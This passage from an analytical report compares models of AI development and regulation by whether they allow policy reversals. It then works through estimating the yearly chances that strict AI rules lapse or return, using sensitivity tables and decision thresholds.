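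Game theorists have mostly studied questions about AI other than policy reversals. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models teams that can cut back on safety to win a race to powerful AI. It has no government that could impose or remove rules. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), by Alalawi and colleagues, models AI users, AI creators, and regulators who may or may not do their job properly. Strategies with higher payoffs spread within each group, so enforcement can weaken as well as strengthen. But regulators change their behaviour because of rewards or users' reactions, not because voters have elected a new government.

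Peterson's model of automated administration, described earlier, does include a change of leader and a later government that only partly repairs the system it inherits. The table compares these models.

| Model | What it studies | How governance enters | Can rules switch back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Automation and economic growth | A cap or tax that the user sets | No |
| AI Futures Project | Dates of AI milestones | Not in its 2025 description | No |
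| *Racing to the Precipice* | Safety in a race between teams | Absent | No |
| Alalawi and colleagues | Trust and enforcement | Regulators adapt to incentives | In principle, but without elections |
| Peterson | Abuse of automated administration | Leaders change and safeguards vary | Partly |

These five models are not a full survey, and a modeller studying economic growth need not predict elections. But anyone who uses a date or growth rate from *GATE* or the AI Futures Project in a scenario also adopts the policy assumption behind it.

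### Estimating the probabilities

The hardest part of building a switching model is choosing the probabilities. Hamilton estimated his from a long record of economic growth, but binding AI rules have existed for only a few years. If strict rules lapsed once in four observed years, the best single estimate would be 25 per cent a year, with a standard 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 81 per cent. Even ten lapses in 40 years would give an interval of about 13 to 41 per cent.

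The American federal record is shorter still. Biden's reporting duty lasted 448 days before Trump ended it, which implies about 0.8 repeals for each year that strict rules are in force. No binding federal duty replaced it in the next 1.9 years, so the estimated rate at which strict rules return is zero. A model fitted to this record alone would predict that strict rules end quickly and never return, reproducing the monotonic assumption only because there is so little data. Even if the chance of a new duty had been 79 per cent a year, there would have been a 5 per cent chance of seeing none in those 1.9 years.

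Older policies provide more data. The studies of federal programmes found that roughly 4.5 per cent ended or changed form each year. A forecaster could combine this rate with the AI record by deciding how many years of evidence it is worth. Counting it as 20 years adds 0.9 expected endings. Including Biden's reporting duty brings the total to 1.9 endings in about 21.2 years, or 9 per cent a year. Counting it as only five years raises the estimate to 20 per cent. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how closely a reporting duty resembles an ordinary federal programme, which can't be determined from these data.

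Experts can use information that has no counterpart in old records, such as a candidate's promise to repeal a law. But their answers may depend on the wording of the question. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics in which the median date for advanced AI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another. Answers also differed greatly depending on whether the survey asked how likely a milestone was by a given year, or by what year the milestone would reach a given probability.

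Anyone asking experts about repeal should ask the question in more than one way. A constant 25 per cent chance each year implies a 68 per cent chance within four years, and an even chance within about 2.4 years. If an expert says 25 per cent for next year but only 40 per cent for the next four, the interviewer should ask why the yearly chance falls so quickly. There may be a good reason, such as an election next year, or the expert may not have thought about the longer period.

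Sensitivity analysis changes the inputs to see how much the results depend on them. The table gives the long-run share of strict years in the two-state model, using the 4.5 per cent rate and two invented alternatives for the chance of a lapse.

| Yearly chance that strict rules lapse | Return chance 5% | Return chance 15% | Return chance 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 53% | 77% | 87% |
| 25% | 17% | 37.5% | 55% |
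| 45% | 10% | 25% | 40% |

The range of 10 to 87 per cent is too wide to present 37.5 per cent as a forecast, but the analysis can still show which input deserves more research. If the rules are strict at the start, the chance that strict rules are in force after four years ranges from 27 to 87 per cent when the lapse rate varies and the return rate stays at 15 per cent. When the return rate varies and the lapse rate stays at 25 per cent, the range is only 37 to 56 per cent. A team with a four-year horizon should therefore first study what makes strict rules lapse. If the rules were already lax, the chance of return would matter more.

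Changing a model's inputs can't reveal what the model leaves out. *GATE* acknowledges this about its own simplifications. Such omissions can matter a lot. For example, the AI Futures Project's median forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later between April and December 2025, more because of improvements to the model than because of new evidence. Similarly, trying different probabilities in the two-state model would not reveal that the chance of restoring strict rules falls as institutions close. An analyst should also try the three-state version and see whether the decision changes.

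Even very uncertain estimates are enough for some decisions. If the laboratory in the earlier example expects repeal to be permanent, it needs to know only whether the yearly chance of repeal is above or below 16 per cent. The forecaster's two estimates, 9 and 20 per cent, fall on opposite sides of that limit, so better evidence would be worth paying for. If building a team cost $10 million instead of $20 million, the limit would rise to 33 per cent, above both estimates, and the laboratory could build the team without deciding between them.
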